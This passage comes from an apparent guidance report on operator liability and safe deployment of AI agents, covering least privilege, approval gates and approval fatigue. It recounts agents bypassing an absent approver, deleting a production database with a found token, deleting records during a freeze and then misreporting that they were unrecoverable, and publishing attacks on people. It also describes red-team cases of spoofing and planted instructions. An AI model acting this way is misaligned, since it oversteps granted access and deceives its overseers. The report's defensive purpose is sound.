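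Maarten Herbosch, whom Abungu also discusses, takes the middle position that a developer or user can be liable if the category of harm was foreseeable, however unusual the way it happened. This looks like the most workable answer for operators, because an agent's permissions give a fair idea of the categories of harm it could cause. An agent that can post may damage a reputation, one that can spend may waste money or buy from a fraudster, and one with write access to a database may destroy records. An operator who granted the permission would find it hard to argue that the corresponding harm was unforeseeable.

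Alice's case is harder because she never gave her agent permission to break into anything. But part of its behavior had a precedent. A member of the group described a real agent that had fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering to approve the change. He was off work in a different time zone, so the agent bypassed the approval and put the fix into the live product. An operator who has heard of this case should expect that an agent might bypass an approver who is unavailable, even though breaking into another company's servers is much more extreme.

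More failures therefore become foreseeable as the public record grows. Htin argues that once a failure has appeared often enough in his proposed database, ignorance of it is no longer an excuse. It is harder for an operator who sets up a blogging agent today to claim surprise than it was for the matplotlib operator in February 2026. How much harder will vary by court, since different judges could take opposite views of the same accident.

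### When an agent may go off the leash

Few operators will work through a formula before they start an agent. The philosopher Seth Lazar offered a simpler norm in MIT Technology Review in March 2026, that only a well-trained dog may go off the leash. For agents, this means an operator starts with close supervision and relaxes it only when the agent has earned that. A short leash means that a person approves every action that is irreversible or that reaches people or systems outside the operator's own, such as a post, message, purchase or login, and checks on the agent often enough to step in.

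The norm fits well with the Hand rule. Training lowers the probability of a bite, and a leash is an easy precaution for an owner who doesn't yet know that probability. A dog that behaves in an empty field may still need a leash in a crowded park, just as Hand thought a moored barge needed more attention in a crowded harbor.

Jordi Weinstock, who teaches at Harvard Law School, extends the comparison in Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026). He rates agents on how dangerous they are and how domesticated, meaning how far a responsible party controls them. Access to money makes an agent much more dangerous. An airline chatbot that promises a discount the airline didn't want to give is a Pomeranian, since it does little harm and has an obvious owner. A military system is a pit bull, dangerous but owned. An agent with no clear owner that empties someone's cryptocurrency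 wallet is a wolf. Weinstock compares "set and forget" agents, which keep running after their task has lapsed, to stray dogs.

He classes the matplotlib agent as a fox, which is not very dangerous but has no owner and is beyond anyone's control. That seems wrong, because it later came out that the agent had an operator throughout, who could message it and shut it down. It was closer to a dog whose owner had taken off its collar and let it roam. The distinction matters because nobody is at fault for what a fox does.

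The comparison is imperfect. Dog owners usually train their own animals, or at least live with them, whereas an operator gets a model that a developer has trained for everyone. A dog's temperament is fairly stable, but an agent's behavior may change when the operator switches models, when the agent edits its own character file, or when a stranger plants text in a page that it reads. A month of good conduct on one model and one kind of task is some evidence of training, but little evidence of how the agent will behave on a different model or with a new audience. An operator who changes the model or the audience would do well to supervise the agent more closely again for a while.

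### "The agent did it" and "I never told it to"

Operators of agents that cause harm tend to offer one of these two defences. "The agent did it" often describes events accurately, and legal theorists take a version of this defence seriously. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes a "responsibility gap", a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004. Neither the developer nor the user could predict what the system would do, and the law cannot hold the machine responsible because it is not a person, so there may be nobody to blame.

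Adam Schiavi, an anesthesiologist and bioethicist at Johns Hopkins, calls this move "responsibility laundering" in Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*. A person shifts the blame onto a machine, which leaves no one responsible. He coined the phrase to warn against granting AI legal personhood, but it also describes the everyday excuse of blaming the agent. An agent can produce an apology, as the matplotlib agent did, but it cannot pay compensation or bear a punishment. Schiavi wants every agent to have a "human-of-record", a named person who authorises what the agent may do and answers for it even when it goes beyond those limits.

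Schiavi's human-of-record would have to answer for the result even after taking every reasonable precaution, while under negligence law an operator who did so owes nothing. But saying that the agent chose the words does little to answer a negligence claim, because the claim is about the operator's own conduct, such as granting the access, skipping the review or going to bed with the timers on. California has gone further with a new law, Assembly Bill 316, which, according to Minnesota Lawyer, stops those who developed or used an AI system from escaping liability by blaming the technology.

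"I never told it to" would matter if the operator were accused of ordering the attack, but it does not answer a claim of negligence, which faults a careless operator for what they failed to prevent. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that courts judge foreseeability objectively, so a document the defendant drafted does not determine what a reasonable person would have foreseen. A written prohibition can even count against its author. The matplotlib agent's character file contained a crude rule against being offensive, which shows some care but also suggests that the file's author had considered that the agent might be offensive.

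A permission clicked through once is a weak defence for similar reasons. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for agents, argues that a single permissions prompt during setup does little once an agent like OpenClaw is acting over time. It places most of the duty on developers, who it says should build agents that keep people involved. But it accepts that a user who signs an informed, specific waiver proportionate to the risk may have to bear more of the fault. An operator who chose "full" after a clear warning is in a weaker position than one who found the program already set that way.

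Blame can also fall too heavily on the person nearest the machine. Htin uses the term "liability sponge" for a human whose main function is to absorb responsibility for a badly designed system. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the automated system had failed to classify her correctly. Uber reached a civil settlement with her family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide. Htin argues that people predictably lose attention in that job, and that the company had designed it. An employee who has to approve hundreds of agent actions an hour could also argue that lapses are predictable and that the employer designed the job.

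That argument is strongest for people who had little control over the setup, and much weaker for a hobbyist who chose the task, the permissions and the schedule. An operator's best defence is to show what they did to prevent the harm. Alice could show the prompt she attached to every task, whereas the matplotlib operator, by their own account, could mostly show messages telling the agent to choose its own responses.

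## Choosing the task and limiting permissions

An operator has the most control over an agent before starting it. At that stage, the operator should decide whether the task suits an agent, list everything the agent could do, remove the access it doesn't need, and test that the limits hold.

### Does the task suit an agent?

In May 2026 ASD's ACSC published guidance on using agents, written jointly with two American agencies, CISA and the NSA, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The six agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive job needs doing at all, because dropping it may be safer than giving it to an agent.

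Taken literally, the six agencies' rule excludes much of what firms already do with agents. Singapore is more permissive. Version 1.5 of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which draws on feedback from more than 60 companies, asks organisations to weigh an agent's risks against its benefits. Under its four parts, organisations should assess and limit the risks before launch, make particular people accountable for the agent, apply technical controls with testing and monitoring, and tell users what the agent can do and what remains their own responsibility. One of its case studies describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, that calculates and pays salaries. The rule would seem to exclude this agent, because payroll is not a low-risk, non-sensitive task.

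For a hobbyist, the two approaches have much the same result. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026) on deploying OpenClaw advises individuals to keep it away from financial transactions and sensitive personal data. A firm that accepts more risk than the six agencies recommend should be able to say which controls make up for it, as Terminal 3 can.

IMDA separates what makes a failure worse from what makes it more likely. Failures are worse in fields that tolerate little error, and when the agent can reach sensitive data, change records or do things that are hard to reverse. They are more likely when the agent plans its own steps, the task is long or subtle, the agent reads untrusted web pages, or several agents interact. An agent from an outside vendor also adds risk, because the organisation may not be able to see how it works. Some jobs don't need an agent. For example, a short script can run a test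 suite and email the result every night, the same way each time.

Some parts of the bug-fixing agent's task are riskier than others. Reading public code and testing a fix on a private copy is low-risk, since tests catch many mistakes and the operator can delete the copy. Submitting the fix takes up volunteers' time, and arguing with them about it can go badly wrong. The operator could therefore limit the agent to preparing fixes for one project whose maintainers accept AI contributions, and have a person talk to the maintainers. The matplotlib operator instead let the agent find its own projects, although anyone can look up a project's policy on AI before sending it code.

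### Listing what the agent could do

A low-risk task can still include a high-risk action, as Alice's class booking did. So the operator should next go through each tool, account and credential and list everything the agent's permissions would let it do if it ignored its instructions. Command-line access lets the agent do nearly anything the computer's user account can do. A browser with saved logins lets it do whatever those sites allow the account owner to do.

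The operator then needs to rate each action by whether anyone can reverse it, whether it reaches people or systems beyond the operator's own, and how much harm it could do. For example, an agent can move a meeting it booked on the wrong day, but nobody can undo the disclosure once the wrong customer has read an email.

According to IMDA, the business software company Dayos rated its IT requests in a similar way before it let an agent handle them, scoring each type on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review every step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, subject to an audit every two weeks. For another 30%, it finds the likely cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer has to approve. The agent doesn't work on the last 10%, which includes security changes and updates to live systems.

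The three tiers are a good model, but Dayos seems too generous in counting password resets as fully reversible. If an impostor requested the reset, the company can change the password back but can't undo whatever the impostor read in the meantime. An operator should rate the consequences of an action as well as the setting it changes.

### Least privilege

Least privilege is the rule that an agent gets only the access its current task requires, and only for as long as the task requires it. The operator therefore has to limit which tools the agent has, what each tool can access, how long the agent's credentials last, and how much it can spend or send.

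An agent with fewer tools has fewer ways to go wrong. IMDA gives the example of a coding assistant that may not need to search the whole web because it already has up-to-date software documentation. IMDA prefers removing a tool to telling the agent not to use it. For OpenClaw, it recommends several agents with narrow roles, such as one for the calendar and another for coding, over a single agent that can do everything.

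A tool can also give an agent more access than its task requires. ASD's ACSC and its partners mention a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The matplotlib agent kept its website's files under the same GitHub account it used for submitting code. A token for the whole account would probably have let it both submit bug fixes and publish blog posts, whereas a token for selected projects could have prevented it from changing the website.

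Credentials should expire when the job ends. The agencies recommend issuing them only when the agent needs them, and withdrawing any extra rights as soon as it has finished the step that required them. The agent should also have its own accounts, so that the operator can cancel them without losing access to anything else. IMDA advises against letting the agent hold real credentials. Instead, the agent puts a placeholder in its request, and a separate program replaces it with the real token from a secure store before the request goes out. If someone tricks the agent into revealing what it has, they get only the placeholder.

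Spending limits work best when something other than the agent enforces them. Before each monthly payroll run at Terminal 3, the human resources director issues the payroll agent a credential valid only for that month. It lists the employee records the agent may use, the caps on expense claims and a ceiling on the total bank transfer. Separate hardware checks every action against those limits and blocks anything outside them. The transfer ceiling would stop a payroll ten times too large, but not one that swapped two employees' pay.

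Operators tend to think less about limiting how much an agent sends. Suppose a maintainer needs 20 minutes to assess each proposed change, and an agent submits 50 overnight. Assessing them would take nearly 17 hours of volunteers' time, even if every submission were polite and easy to close. A cap of two submissions a week would limit this to 40 minutes a week.

### The nine-second deletion

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. According to TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'*, it ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It looked for a token that would authorise the deletion and found a forgotten one in an unrelated file. Railway's interface did not require confirmation,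 so a single request deleted the live data and the backups stored with it. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours.

The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that the company had not realised the token allowed the deletion, and that it eventually recovered the data. The Verge advises some caution about the details because part of the account comes from the agent's explanation of what it did.

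The PocketOS agent could delete the database because it could read a file containing a token that Railway accepted, although nobody at PocketOS had decided to give it that permission. An inventory of only the agent's tools would have missed this. Before launch, an operator should search every folder the agent can read for stored keys and move them elsewhere. Backups should also require a different credential from the data they protect, so that a single mistake can't destroy both.

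### Scope creep and the confused deputy

An agent's permissions can gradually grow beyond what its task needs, a problem known as scope creep. An operator might let the bug-fixing agent publish a software release and then forget to revoke the permission. In a firm, different teams may add access separately, and people may start using new agents without recording them. The six agencies recommend keeping a central register of approved agents and refusing access to any agent not on it.

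Excess access is dangerous partly because other people can use it. Security engineers call a trusted program a "confused deputy" when someone with fewer rights gets it to use its rights on their behalf. The insider who had a patching agent delete the firewall logs exploited one. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe another in a purchasing scenario. A company gives an agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it sets the agent up. An attacker breaks into a minor tool the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments through the agent. The activity looks like a trusted agent's usual work in the logs, so the company is slow to notice.

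A stranger could plant instructions in a bug report that trick the bug-fixing agent into misusing its permissions, so the agent should have no access to the operator's files.

Checking permissions only at start-up makes this worse. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer support agent gets its access approved when it starts and keeps relying on that approval. An attacker who later takes over its scheduling add-on can use account-management functions that should have required a new check for each request, and from there reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. A check at each use would verify that the agent may still take that action, on that record, for that person. It would also make an operator's withdrawal of a permission take effect at once.

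Saved approvals raise a similar problem, because an old approval could cover an action the developer has never seen. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, lets a developer approve a command permanently for a project. In IMDA's example, a developer has approved a command that downloads a page of documentation. If a later command begins the same way but also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can prompt the developer for approval again.

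### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when agents with very few restrictions deal with people other than their owners. They set up six OpenClaw agents on separate virtual machines, with email, memory files, accounts on the chat service Discord and unrestricted command-line access. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave. The paper describes eleven main cases, nearly all of them failures, and five more in which the attempt did not work. The team was looking for any weakness it could find, so these numbers can't be turned into a failure rate.

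In the first case, a researcher who did not own the agent emailed it a made-up password and later asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting email. When she kept pressing, it suggested resetting the whole email account, and she agreed. The agent then wiped the mail server on its own machine and reported that the password was gone. The agent's owner had to reinstall the server by hand. The reset did not affect the mailbox at Proton Mail, the outside email provider, so the message was still there.

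The agent should not have taken this instruction from a stranger, but its permissions were also badly matched to the job. It had no tool for deleting a single email, but it had access to the command line, which could delete almost anything. Limiting an agent to a few tools doesn't amount to least privilege if one of them is the command line. If the agent had been given a tool for deleting single emails instead, the worst outcome would have been one lost email.

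Other cases depended on who the agent thought its owner was. One researcher changed his Discord display name to match the owner's. In the channel where they had already talked, the agent noticed that his account number was different and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, it accepted the name, deleted its memory and configuration files, and gave him administrative access. An operator can reduce this risk by having the software accept commands only from a fixed account number, since anyone can copy a display name.

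### The instruction file is a permission too

An agent's instruction files influence how it uses every other permission, so an inventory of its permissions should include the ability to edit those files. OpenClaw agents have this ability by default.

Someone can attack those files without access to the operator's computer. In one case that Shapira and colleagues describe, a researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. The agent saved a link to the document in its memory file, but the document stayed online, where the researcher could change it at any time. He added "holidays" that called for agents to behave in particular ways. On one holiday, the agent tried to get other agents to shut down. It also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned, and it sent the link to another agent without being asked.

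Only the operator should be able to edit the standing instructions, using an account that the agent can't use. The agent can propose changes for the operator to accept or reject. The instructions should not link to documents that other people can edit. The agent also needs to write its own notes, which should go in a separate folder, but the model reads both notes and instructions as text, so it may follow a note as if it were an instruction. IMDA gives an example of two planted notes. One tells the agent to gather all financial data in one place when it prepares a report, and the other tells it to copy any such collection to an outside backup. Each note looks harmless by itself, but an agent that follows both leaks the data. The operator therefore has to read through the notes from time to time, or clear them.

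Every change to the instructions also needs a recorded date and author. Version control software, which programmers already use, records both and works just as well for instructions, as long as the agent can't alter the record. Shapira and colleagues had enough history to chart the edits to one agent's files, but the matplotlib operator could not say when two entries in SOUL.md had appeared.

IMDA suggests a light review for small changes, such as refining a prompt, and a full review for a new model or more autonomy. For an agent that writes to strangers, a light review of prompt changes seems insufficient. An operator could easily have classed the three-word instruction "Don't stand down" as a refinement.

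### Whom a sandbox protects

Operators often treat a sandbox as the main safety measure, and it does protect them. IMDA recommends running OpenClaw on a separate device or cloud machine. It warns that programs sometimes break out of virtual machines and software containers, so these may not be enough without further safeguards.

The six agents in *Agents of Chaos* all ran in sandboxes, which did little to protect the people they could write to. One agent's sandbox kept its owner's computer safe, but the agent still published an account of its first week that named six researchers without their consent. In a later test, a researcher posing as the owner told the same agent about an invented emergency involving a named man and asked it to warn everyone. The agent emailed the accusation to its contacts, and people started asking about it within minutes. It would also have posted the accusation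 on Moltbook if its account there had not been suspended for an unrelated reason.

To protect other people, the operator has to control what leaves the sandbox. IMDA suggests sending all outgoing traffic through a program that permits only approved services, limits the number of requests and can inspect them. This would keep the agent off unapproved sites, but a bug-fixing agent needs GitHub, so it could still post a rude comment there. To prevent that, the operator has to restrict the account's permissions and require approval for each message.

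### A permission table for the bug-fixing agent

The table below applies these limits to an agent that prepares fixes for one project. "Impossible" means the agent has no technical means of taking the action, whatever anyone tells it.

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Reach and possible harm | Setting | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the project's code, bug reports and documentation | Nothing to undo | The text may contain planted instructions | Allowed | Network access to approved sites only |
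| Edit a private copy and run tests | Yes, by deleting the copy | The agent's own machine | Allowed | A separate machine with no personal files |
| Write notes for later sessions | Yes | Planted text could influence later work | Allowed | A notes folder apart from the instructions |
| Install a new software package | Usually | Malicious code could run in the sandbox | With approval | Block on unapproved downloads |
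| Submit a fix | Partly: maintainers can close it but have already spent time on it | Volunteers' time | With approval, at most two a week | Token held by a separate program |
| Reply to a maintainer | Partly: others may have read or copied it | A named person's time and reputation | With approval | Token held by a separate program |
| Publish a blog post, send email or use social media | Rarely | Anyone's reputation | Impossible | No accounts, and a token limited to this project |
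| Merge code or publish a release | Only for people who haven't installed it | Everyone who uses the software | Impossible | No such rights on the account |
| Buy anything | Sometimes | The operator's money | Impossible | No payment details, and a capped model account |
| Change its instructions, permissions or schedule | Yes, if the operator keeps old versions | Could loosen every other limit | Impossible | Files and settings that its account can't edit |

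If the agent had the GitHub token on its own machine, it could submit fixes and replies from the command line and bypass the approval gate. A separate program therefore has to hold the token and use it only after a person has approved the fix or reply. The gate can also enforce limits that GitHub's own settings may not offer, such as allowing submissions but not comments.

With these settings, the matplotlib agent could still have written its attack, but it would have had no blog to publish it on. If it had tried to post the attack as a comment, the operator would have seen the text first, but might still have approved it.

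The table will differ from task to task. An agent that runs a company blog, for example, needs permission to post, though perhaps only drafts. A hobbyist can enforce most of the limits above with a spare computer, a new GitHub account and a spending cap on the model account. Setting up the separate program that holds the token takes more skill, but someone who can't do it can go without the token and submit the agent's fixes by hand.

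### Testing the limits

Settings don't always do what their labels suggest. IMDA notes that a rule blocking network access may have no effect because of an underlying setting. It recommends testing the limits by asking the agent to do things it shouldn't be able to do, such as read a file outside its folder. The operator can also ask it to "clean up the folder" and check that it stops for approval before deleting anything. If the agent declines a request, the operator learns only that it followed an instruction that time, and still needs to see an actual attempt fail.

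Operators can give an agent more access once it has done well with less, in keeping with Lazar's leash norm. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, for example, first introduced coding agents among its own staff, on less critical systems, and did not let the agents connect to outside tools. During that period it built central logging and a list of approved tools, and it is now extending the agents to other parts of government. The six agencies add that an operator should be just as ready to take access away after a failure.

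### Is a restricted agent still useful?

Dania Durnas, who writes for the security company Aikido, thinks that making OpenClaw fully safe is a lost cause. In a passage quoted on The Shamblog, she argues that "it's only useful when it's dangerous" and that removing its dangerous capabilities leaves you with a more complicated version of ChatGPT.

IMDA partly agrees. It accepts that safety trades off against helpfulness, and that a personal assistant needs autonomy and broad access to data to be much help. It asks that people who accept the risk do so deliberately, not because they overlooked a default setting.

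Durnas's point is strong for a general assistant. Someone who wants one agent to handle whatever comes up can't list the permissions it will need, and each one they remove makes some future request fail. Splitting the work between several narrow agents has a drawback too, since the calendar agent won't have access to a deadline that appears only in the coding agent's context.

The argument is much weaker for an agent with a defined job. Being able to read tax returns or send email does not make the bug-fixing agent better at fixing bugs. Dayos says that its agent, which is barred from handling 10% of requests and needs an engineer's approval for another 30%, replaced a commercial system and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. Dayos sells the platform the agent runs on, so its account is not independent, but it suggests that a restricted agent can be worth having.

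Operators can also give an agent wide access to information without giving it wide freedom to act on other people. Stability Solutions, a data company, gives its 26 internal agents as much information about the business as it can. When it built an agent to talk to outsiders, it gave that agent a selected set of data, and its employees check what outsiders write before the agent sees it. The riskiest arrangement is a single agent that can read private files, take in text from strangers and send messages out, because an instruction planted in that text can make the agent send the files to a thief. Removing any one of these abilities makes the theft much harder.

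Restrictions can save an operator effort. GovTech found that constant approval requests tired people out, so it let developers run agents in sandboxes, where some commands need no approval because the agents can reach less. Some tasks need one agent with access to everything, and for those the six agencies in effect advise against using an agent yet.

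## Requiring approval before consequential actions

The bug-fixing agent's permission table requires a person's approval for installing new software, submitting a fix and replying to a maintainer. These approval gates achieve little if the person clicks "approve" without reading, and the published evidence suggests many people do. So the operator has to choose which actions to gate, build gates the agent can't bypass, and keep the requests few enough for the person to read.

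### How a short leash works

On a short leash, the bug-fixing agent reads code, edits its private copy and runs tests without asking anyone. Anything that would reach other people goes through five steps:

1. The agent drafts the action, such as a reply to a maintainer, and puts it in a queue. It has no means of sending the reply itself.
2. The operator sees the full text, the account it will come from, who will receive it and the message it answers.
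3. The operator approves, edits or rejects the draft.
4. A separate program, which holds the GitHub token, checks that nothing relevant has changed, sends exactly the approved text and records what it sent.
5. If the operator doesn't answer, nothing goes out.

The operator also reads the agent's log at set times, because the approval queue shows only what the agent proposes to do. The agent can still work overnight, since a bug fix can usually wait until someone reads it in the morning.

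### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, sorts agents by the role they leave to the user. It uses "operator" only for the most hands-on role, which is narrower than this report's use of the word.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | The bug-fixing agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request | The person writes the fix and the agent suggests lines of code |
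| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over any task | The person writes the fix while the agent writes the tests |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads | The agent asks which of two approaches to take |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in when the agent is stuck, lacks a credential or needs sign-off | The agent prepares the whole fix and the person approves its submission |
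| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can only shut the agent down | The agent finds projects, submits fixes and answers comments alone |

The essay treats the level as a design choice, separate from the agent's capability. An operator can also mix levels within one agent. A short leash is roughly level 5 for reading and testing, and level 4 for anything that leaves the machine. The matplotlib operator could send messages to their agent, so the agent wasn't strictly at level 5, but the operator was only an observer when it published a blog post.

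According to the essay, level 4, where an agent needs approval only for consequential actions, suits work with many low-stakes decisions. The essay leaves open how to stop approvers from accepting requests without reviewing them, and how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to ask about. An operator can avoid the second problem by listing in advance the actions that need approval.

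### Which actions need a gate

UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, sorts actions by their consequences and whether they can be reversed. Reading files and editing a private copy can run automatically. A draft that colleagues can see requires a notification. Sending email, publishing grades or releasing software needs a person to approve the exact action. Deleting data needs approval from two people, or an emergency procedure with stronger identity checks and a review afterwards.

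Commitments also need approval, although they can look like ordinary messages. *Acting with AI* recounts a New York Times report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay for the sponsorship, and ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Requiring approval only for payments might not have stopped the agreement, because the agent made the commitment in a message.

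Requiring approval only for serious actions should not produce many requests. In a February 2026 study, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls on its public service were irreversible. At that rate, an agent making 2,000 calls a week would need approval about 16 times. Reversible external actions would add to that number. The estimate also relies on Claude's own classification of the calls.

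The person approving an action may also need to see more than the action itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge it may be elsewhere. For example, the matplotlib agent's comment on GitHub told the maintainers to judge the code and not the coder, and included a link. Someone who saw only the comment could have thought it merely rude, because the attack was on the linked page. Approval requests should therefore include the content of any linked page, and publishing that page should require separate approval.

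### What makes a gate real

Telling an agent to ask first does not prevent it from acting without approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told her agent to "confirm before acting". It started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop. The UT Austin slides cover a similar failure from July 2025 on Replit, a coding platform. The user had repeatedly declared a freeze on changes, but the agent had a working credential for the live database and deleted records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. It then wrongly said that nobody could restore the data.

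Software therefore has to enforce the approval requirement, and the model must not be able to override it. Programmers have to build this check because a scheduled job has nobody at the keyboard to answer a permission prompt. In UT Austin's design, the software computes a digest of the proposed action, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. A person's approval is valid only for that digest. A draft can wait in the queue overnight, but an approval works only once and expires 15 minutes after the person gives it.

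Just before acting, the software checks that the circumstances haven't changed since the person saw them. If the maintainer has since withdrawn a criticism, a reply to it may no longer make sense, and the agent has to prepare a new one. Approving a goal does not mean approving the actions the agent takes to reach it. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lets users approve an action once or approve that type of action for a whole session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. Session approval may be fine for running tests, but it would let the agent send strangers every message after the first without the user reading it.

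An agent must treat the lack of a response as a refusal. If it treats an approver's absence as permission, it will do its riskiest work when nobody is watching, as one agent did when it put a fix into a live product while the head of engineering was off work. A refusal must also cover every other way of getting the same result. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another way when someone denies a request. If the operator rejects a GitHub comment, the agent should not be able to email the same text to the maintainer.

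### How people use approval prompts

Anthropic's February study found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That can work well for code on the user's own machine, but interrupting an agent can't undo an email it has already sent.

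Users who get approval prompts nearly always accept them. Anthropic reported an acceptance rate of 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so these rates don't prove that users were careless.

The second of those articles reports a more worrying experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user, and Anthropic was making the case for an automated alternative. Still, low stakes don't easily explain why the rejection rate fell so much as the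 session went on.

Yan found better results among people who don't work in software. In the study, 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve or reject each action separately blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. But they made only 18 decisions, each with a plain-language description, and more than a third of the actions were excessive. A real operator may see hundreds of harmless requests before a bad one, which makes the bad one harder to notice.

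People's decisions varied a lot with the type of action. When asked about each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, 35% let it read private messages, and 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. People seem warier of publication than of the other two actions.

Another group in the same study first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They blocked only about 40% of the overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. The groups' interfaces differed in several ways, so Yan doesn't attribute the result to any single feature. But an operator who already knows that a task never requires some action would do better to choose "never" than to rely on refusing it later.

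Poorly written approval prompts make all this worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval prompt was uninformative. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

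### Reducing approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests as they pile up. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical guards for the same coding agent. One sends its reviewer five actions to approve, and the reviewer reads each request carefully. The other sends hundreds, and by the three-hundredth the reviewer approves a malicious action out of habit. The guard that sends more requests gives worse protection, so an operator should treat the reviewer's attention as a limited resource.

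The simplest remedy is to need fewer approvals. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use, because the agent could work freely inside fixed boundaries. "Always allow" buttons also reduce prompts, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that they silently widen what the agent may do. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff who used Codex had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", even though such a command can do almost anything.

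Another remedy is to batch approvals. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they evidently engage more with plans. Some of those rejections will reflect a preference for another approach rather than a danger the user spotted. An operator who approves a plan to "reply to the maintainer" also hasn't checked the wording of the reply. The operator can read several draft messages in one sitting but should still decide on each separately.

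A second model can also screen requests before they reach a person. Trębacz and colleagues built such a reviewer for Codex and illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The agent carried out 9,280 of them in its sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user, but the reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. After the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3. In tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic examples of agents overstepping their instructions.

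Anthropic's version, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the company had shown to the 1,053 testers. By default, Claude Code asked users to approve each action until August 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans.

These reviewers can mistake a vague instruction for consent, which matters for outward actions. Anthropic tested an early version of auto mode on 52 real cases of overeager behavior, and it missed 17%. In most of the misses, the reviewer detected the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up" a proposed change without agreeing to let it overwrite the project's history. The matplotlib operator's "respond how you want" is just as vague, and a screening model could easily have treated it as permission to publish.

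The two companies' published tests also focus on destructive commands, leaked data and planted instructions, so they give little indication of how often a reviewer would catch a false accusation against a volunteer. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, and Trębacz and colleagues say their system guarantees nothing. For the bug-fixing agent, a second model seems a reasonable way to screen software installations, but a person should read the replies.

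Operators can also make careless approval harder. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests adding deliberate friction, flagging low-quality approvals and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from the output they approve. The last measure might rule out an employee whose deadline depends on the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a feature of Amazon's Bedrock Agents that lets a person change an action's details before it runs. This could help because it is hard to edit a message, for example, without reading it. An employer could also copy Anthropic's experiment and occasionally plant a harmless fake request to see whether reviewers notice.

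### Lengthening the leash on evidence

Lazar's leash norm lets an agent earn more freedom, and a simple calculation shows how much a clean record is worth. Suppose that a person has reviewed n actions and found no harm. If each action has the same independent probability p of doing harm, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

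Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

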